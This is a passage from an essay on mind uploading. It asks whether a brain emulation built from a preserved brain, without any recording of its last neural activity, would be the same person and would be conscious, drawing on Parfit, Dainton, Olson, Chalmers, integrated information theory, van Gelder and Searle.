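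The same document includes a possible exception. Johansson and colleagues (2014) trained neurons in a ferret's cerebellum, a region that helps time movements, by stimulating their inputs directly. The cells learned to pause their firing after a particular delay, although nothing in the input marked it. They still did so when drugs blocked the neighbouring inhibitory cells, so the timing seems to come from inside the neuron. A map of synapses could miss such a memory, but a molecular scan might find it.

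The main prize was still on offer in November 2025, when the podcast Brain Inspired recorded a panel on it at the Society for Neuroscience conference. The panellists, who included Dorkenwald and Randal Koene, discussed how hard it is even to define a non-trivial memory and how much human labour it takes to correct a connectome. The group that offers the main prize also awards smaller prizes for progress, and the Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) announced a public discussion of that year's candidates.

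A win would show that the brain's structure holds at least one learned memory and that people can read that memory without recordings from that animal. It would prove much less than an emulation would, because telling which of two sounds a mouse fears takes only one bit of information. Someone might find that bit by comparing a few synapses, without knowing the parameters that make the rest of the brain run.

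Finding a memory in a scan of a dead brain may take more than a list of connections. A study of the mouse hippocampus that the Carboncopies Foundation featured in May 2025 used detailed imaging to look for traces of a memory. Neurons that had been active during learning were not much more likely to connect to one another than to other neurons. Instead, more of their output sites contacted several receiving cells at once, whether or not those cells had also been active, and some synapses had grown. A decoder that searched the map for a tightly connected group of neurons would probably have missed this memory, even though the enlarged synapses were visible in the same images.

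## Would an emulation built without recorded activity be the same mind?

Suppose the compiler that Kording and colleagues propose works perfectly. It gives a builder the right wiring and parameters from a woman's preserved brain, but nobody recorded what her neurons were doing when she died, so the builder starts the emulation from typical values. The emulation recognizes photographs of her children. Her family could accept all the evidence from flies and surgical patients and still doubt that she has survived, or that the emulation feels anything.

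### What goes missing with the last moment

Philosophers call a mental state occurrent if it is happening now, like a toothache or the thought that it has started to rain. A dispositional state is a lasting tendency or ability to think, feel or act in some way. A person in dreamless sleep can still believe that Lisbon is in Portugal, know how to swim and have a quick temper.

In the four-part model, occurrent states are part of x, while dispositions depend mostly on W and p. Without a recording of x, the emulation loses the woman's last thought and whatever she was seeing and feeling. It keeps her anxious temperament but loses the anxiety she felt that afternoon because the builder replaced her neuromodulator levels with typical ones.

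The two distinctions don't match perfectly. If she heard an hour before her death that her sister was engaged, she went on believing it while she thought about other things, so the belief was dispositional. But it may have depended on enzymes that the scan missed, in which case someone would have to tell the emulation the news again. A trait such as her fear of dogs could also depend on firing alone, like the toy population's active state, but that is unlikely because some patients recover from electrical silence.

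Philosophers of personal identity rarely discuss firing patterns, so we have to work out what their views imply about a missing recording.

### Parfit's sleeping pill

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits. A person today is strongly connected to a person tomorrow if they have at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Continuity requires only an unbroken chain of strong connections, so a woman of 80 can be continuous with a girl of eight whose days she has mostly forgotten.

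By this standard, the missing moment hardly matters. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a sleeping pill leaves people awake for an hour but stops them from remembering the second half. Whoever wakes up in the morning continues from before that half-hour, so the person living through it is on a branch that leads nowhere. The woman was in much the same position just before her death. Parfit denies that being on such a branch while a replica lives on is almost as bad as ordinary death.

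Parfit's best-known example is a machine that records every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and builds a replica on Mars. He thinks the replica would not strictly be him, because it would not have his brain, but that this doesn't matter, since "being destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival". He would count a patient revived after her brain had fallen silent as the same person, because she has both her old brain and her old psychology. On his view, the emulation would not be the dead woman, but it would preserve what matters in survival, provided it had a mental life at all. A recording of her last state would add a few psychological connections to the many that the emulation would already have.

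### Dainton's stream of experience

Dainton, in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), thinks psychological continuity is the wrong kind of continuity for identity. If someone gradually changed your memories and character while you listened to a song, but your experience flowed on without a break, it is easy to imagine that you would still be there at the end. Dainton and Bayne had already argued in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* (2005) that continuity of experience matters more to identity than psychological continuity.

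Taken literally, this would make dreamless sleep fatal. Dainton avoids that result by treating a person as a set of capacities for experience, so a person survives a period without experience as long as those capacities last. In a reply to Dainton, the philosopher David Chalmers summarizes the idea roughly as saying that experiences on either side of a gap are continuous if they would have belonged to a single stream had the brain stayed conscious in between.

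The capacity may not survive at 18 °C, when no stimulus could wake the patient. Dainton and Bayne suggest that a person survives a temporary loss of the capacity if her brain will regain it when left to itself under normal conditions. A patient whose circulation has stopped fails that test, because she would die if the surgeons left her alone. Dainton could reply that warmth and blood are just part of what triggers an intact capacity. He also considers a looser view, on which a defective capacity is enough if a fairly minor change would repair it. The patient survives on either view, regardless of what her neurons were doing before they stopped.

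The preserved brain is in a worse position, because glutaraldehyde has bonded its proteins together and undoing that would not be a minor change. According to Chalmers, Dainton's view implies that a person would survive the gradual replacement of her neurons but not a destructive scan. A recording of the woman's final state might let the emulation finish the sentence she was thinking without noticing a break, but Dainton would still count its experience as a new stream, even though it began where hers stopped.

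A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that many people have much the same range of possible experiences. Dainton seems to need causal links between earlier and later streams of consciousness to say which continues which, but he has ruled those out. Emulation makes the problem worse, because two copies built from one scan would have identical capacities.

### A person as an organism

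Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, starts from the idea that we are material things, most likely organisms. A living body replaces nearly all its matter over time, but no material thing can replace all its matter at once. He argues that a person can't be sent by telegraph any more than a shoe can. Scanning an organism doesn't move it into a computer, whether or not the organism survives the scan.

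On this view, firing hardly matters to identity. The patient on the operating table is the same organism at 18 °C as at 37 °C. Most philosophers who hold the biological view think a person can survive even in a permanent coma, as long as the body stays alive. The woman whose brain the builder scanned is dead whether or not anyone recorded her last spikes, because a recording only adds data.

Olson uses a story about Wittgenstein to show how little the data can tell us about whether an emulation is the original person or a replica. He imagines that a detailed scan of Wittgenstein's brain survives from shortly before his death. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica about his work, because questioning the real Wittgenstein might traumatize him. The Austrian society wants to bring the real Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. Both societies would have to do the same thing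 with the scan, so one couldn't get a replica while the other got the original. Adding his last firing pattern to the scan wouldn't help, since both societies could use it.

*Personal Identity and the Self* describes brain transplants as the classic challenge to the biological view. If a surgeon moved your brain into another body, you would probably expect to wake up there, even if a machine kept your old body alive. But this example does little to show that an emulation would be you. Olson replies that even if we are brains, a brain is also a physical object, and scanning it doesn't turn it into information.

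Some defenders of uploading say that a person is a pattern. Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which recalls Seung's stream. Olson answers that a pattern is a property that many things can share, and that properties don't think or fall asleep. At most, a person is a particular thing that has the pattern. That seems right, but a follower of Parfit can accept it and still not mind being replaced by a replica, since Parfit never claimed that the replica was strictly the same person.

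### A hundred months or an instant

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) finds strong arguments on both sides. Suppose a harmless scan produces a digital copy of Dave, and Dave then walks out of the clinic. It is natural to say that the man who walked out is Dave and the copy is someone else. It's hard to see why killing the man would turn the copy into Dave.

Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same job. No single operation seems to kill him, so the artificial Dave at the end of 100 months seems to be Dave. Surgeons could shorten the whole process to hours, minutes or even seconds, at which point it would be almost the same as the destructive scan that counts as death under the first argument.

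Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. He is more confident that they would survive gradual uploading. He thinks that reviving a preserved brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, while an emulation built from that brain raises the same doubts as any destructive scan.

Gradual uploading does need recordings. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches itself to a living neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place. The learning amounts to recording from the original brain one cell at a time, so people who would accept only this method are committed to recording the individual, though their reason is to avoid a sudden break. The method can't be used on someone who has already died, because the brain has to keep running while the devices take over.

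Chalmers also accepts an inexact copy. He thinks an upload's parts need to match the original's only to within something like the brain's ordinary background noise, so that the upload does things the person might have done. Nolte's two simulations of the same tissue diverged quickly, so the original brain would probably fail a stricter standard too.

### Are revived patients new people?

Some critics of uploading hold that a person lasts only as long as some neural activity continues. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, argues that this view leads to an absurd result. If people end when their neural activity falls too low, there must be some body temperature at which that happens. Suppose it is 12 °C, and Alice and Bob both recover from near-drowning in icy water with their memories and characters intact. If Alice cooled to just below 12 °C and Bob only to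 13 °C, then Alice is a copy for the rest of her life and Bob is the original. No test could detect the difference, and it's hard to imagine Alice's family believing she was a copy.

This is a good argument against requiring unbroken firing. A defender can reply that a few of Alice's neurons may have kept firing, since scalp electrodes can't rule that out. But then it is hard to explain why so little activity, holding so little of her mind, should decide whether she survives. In *She won't be me*, Blackmore takes the more radical view that nobody survives from one moment to the next. If she's right, a pause in firing is no more a threat to Alice's survival than an ordinary second is to anyone's.

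A more common reply is that Alice's living brain was there the whole time. Wiley lists four kinds of break that a procedure can involve, which help show how strong this reply is. The table applies his list to several procedures, including surgery and an emulation that starts from a recorded state.

| Procedure | Sudden move to a new place | New matter all at once | Activity pauses | Activity restarts from scratch |
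|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery that silences the brain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviving a frozen brain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual replacement | No | No | No | No |
| Instant teleportation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scan and copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scan and copy with a recorded state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Surgical patients are evidence that people survive the breaks in the last two columns. They aren't evidence either way about the first two, because every patient wakes up with the brain she had before. We also can't tell from these cases whether her memories or her brain make her the same person, because she keeps both.

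So the reply is fair, but it replaces the claim about firing with a claim that the brain itself matters. A recorded state can't address that concern, because it would change only the last column, where the evidence from the patients suggests that a break is harmless.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive even instant teleportation, which involves no break in activity. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation with new matter, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person dies. In the 2020 survey, which covered uploading directly, about 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent survival.

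Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject the preference for gradual replacement. In a later essay, Wiley points out that gradual replacement still makes each neuron's function jump a small fraction of a millimetre to the device beside it. He asks why a small jump is safe if a large one is deadly. On Olson's principle, the answer may be that a material thing can survive losing its parts one by one but not all at once, however short the distance.

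### Activity that consciousness may need

None of this matters much to the family if the emulation has no experiences. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialized systems at once. This involves a sudden spread of activity that Dehaene calls ignition. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory has a weaker requirement. When you see a face, signals first travel from early visual areas to later ones, and on Lamme's view, the experience depends on the later areas sending signals back.

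Both theories require certain activity to occur, but neither requires anyone to have recorded it. A brain waking from anaesthesia has to produce ignition or feedback again, and an emulation could do the same. However, the builder would have to guess the neuromodulator levels, and a wrong guess could leave an otherwise perfect copy in permanent deep sleep.

All this assumes that a simulated feedback loop counts as a feedback loop. The assumption is natural for workspace theory, which describes how information moves between systems. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) notes that, on this theory, a machine with a workspace could have something like consciousness. But someone who thinks recurrent processing has to happen in living tissue would reject the assumption, even if the emulation were built using a recording of the original's feedback.

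### What a silent neuron contributes

Integrated information theory gives firing a less direct role. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features of experience, such as its unity, and argue that a physical system can have them only if its parts affect one another in ways that the separate parts can't account for. Φ (phi) measures how much of this causal structure is lost when the system is divided at its weakest point. If none is lost, Φ is 0 and the system as a whole isn't conscious. Feedback also matters to the theory because, as *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains, a system whose signals only run forward can't integrate information in the required sense.

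In this theory, a neuron can contribute by staying silent. Suppose that neuron C fires whenever A or B fired a moment earlier. If C is silent, neither A nor B fired, which rules out the other three possible earlier states (both firing, only A, or only B). If a drug has disabled C, it is silent whatever A and B did, so all four states remain possible.

Tononi and Koch conclude that a nearly silent cortex could be conscious, perhaps as in meditation that aims at awareness without content, but that a cortex switched off by a drug could not, even if exactly the same neurons were silent in both. If they are right, a perfect recording of firing isn't enough to tell whether a brain is conscious. A cooled brain seems closer to the drugged one, since at low temperatures its cortex stops responding to signals from the body.

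The firing pattern still matters for what an experience is like. While someone watches a film, the neurons that fire and those that stay silent together determine whether the experience is of an actress's face or of a book. A recording could therefore help a builder recreate a particular experience, but the theory doesn't require a recording for there to be any experience at all.

### Why the computer itself might be the problem

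Integrated information theory applies to physical parts, which counts against an emulation on an ordinary computer being conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer as a whole would probably not form one causal entity, whatever software it ran. It would break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that this applies even to a flawless simulation of a human brain.

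In the perturbation test that the theory's supporters use for people, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. In someone who is awake, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under general anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes stereotyped. An emulation might give exactly the right response to a simulated pulse, but Tononi and Koch would still expect the computer to experience "next to nothing".

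Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue against views like this. As circuits that do the same job replace Dave's neurons, he behaves as before and still insists that he is conscious. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have destroyed all of it. If it faded, at some stage he would have lost much of his experience, perhaps all colour, without noticing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Dave's consciousness remains than that either of these things happens.

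Tononi and Koch are more willing than Chalmers to accept sudden changes in consciousness, so they don't fully share the intuition his argument depends on. They predict that if someone gradually weakened the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, at some point a tiny further change would split one conscious mind into two.

*The unfolding argument* (2019), by Doerig and colleagues, raises a different objection. For a limited period, a network without feedback can reproduce the inputs and outputs of a network with feedback. Under integrated information theory, only the network with feedback is conscious, although no experiment on their behaviour could tell the two apart. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or untestable. Its supporters can reply that behaviour was never supposed to establish whether a system is conscious, but then it's unclear what evidence would.

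### Van Gelder's governor

Some doubts about emulation come from the idea that the mind is a process in time and not a stored program. Tim van Gelder made the best-known case for this in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms, which swing outwards as the engine speeds up and gradually close the steam valve. The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, whereas a computer program would repeatedly measure the speed, calculate the error and adjust the valve in separate steps. Van Gelder suggests that thinking may be more like the governor than like a computer program.

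For a spindle turning at speed ω, the angle θ between an arm and the vertical obeys:

d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arm and r is the friction. If the spindle turns at a fixed speed ω that is high enough to lift the arms, they settle at the angle θ where cos θ = g/(lω²). With arms half a metre long and a spindle turning about once a second (ω = 6 radians per second), that angle is about 57 degrees. Arms released from rest at either 20 or 80 degrees end up there.

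So rebuilding a dynamical system doesn't always require a record of its state at a particular moment. An engineer rebuilding this governor would need to know the length of its arms and the friction, but not the angle of the arms at a given moment. Other dynamical systems, such as the toy population, do depend on their starting state. Calling the brain a dynamical system doesn't tell us which kind it is, and we need experiments such as the cold operations to find out. Van Gelder's view is also compatible with the four-part model, which describes continuous change. On his view, though, an emulation has to get the timing right, including the timing of its exchanges with a body.

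A computer can calculate the angle of a centrifugal governor's arms, but the calculation doesn't control the speed of a real engine. If thinking is a process of this kind, someone could ask whether a computer that simulates it is really thinking.

### Searle's water pipes

John Searle answers no in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He considers a program that reproduces the sequence of firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, then replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. The man follows instructions in English, and correct answers in Chinese come out, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

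Searle therefore allows his opponents even more recorded activity than the state claim asks for, and he still isn't satisfied. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) describes his related argument that what counts as information, in the engineer's sense, depends on an observer, while consciousness doesn't. A file of spike times would be information of this kind.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of, and others only on how its parts affect one another. If gradual replacement leaves Dave's consciousness intact, then consciousness depends only on how the parts affect one another, and a good enough simulation should have it. Searle thinks consciousness depends on what a thing is made of, or at least requires the right physical causes.

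Neither Searle nor integrated information theory rules out every artificial brain. Searle accepts that a machine with the brain's causal powers could think, and *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Someone who shares these doubts should ask for physical circuits that act on one another as neurons do. The builders would still need to know how strong each connection was and how readily each unit fired, but they could start the circuits from a typical resting state.
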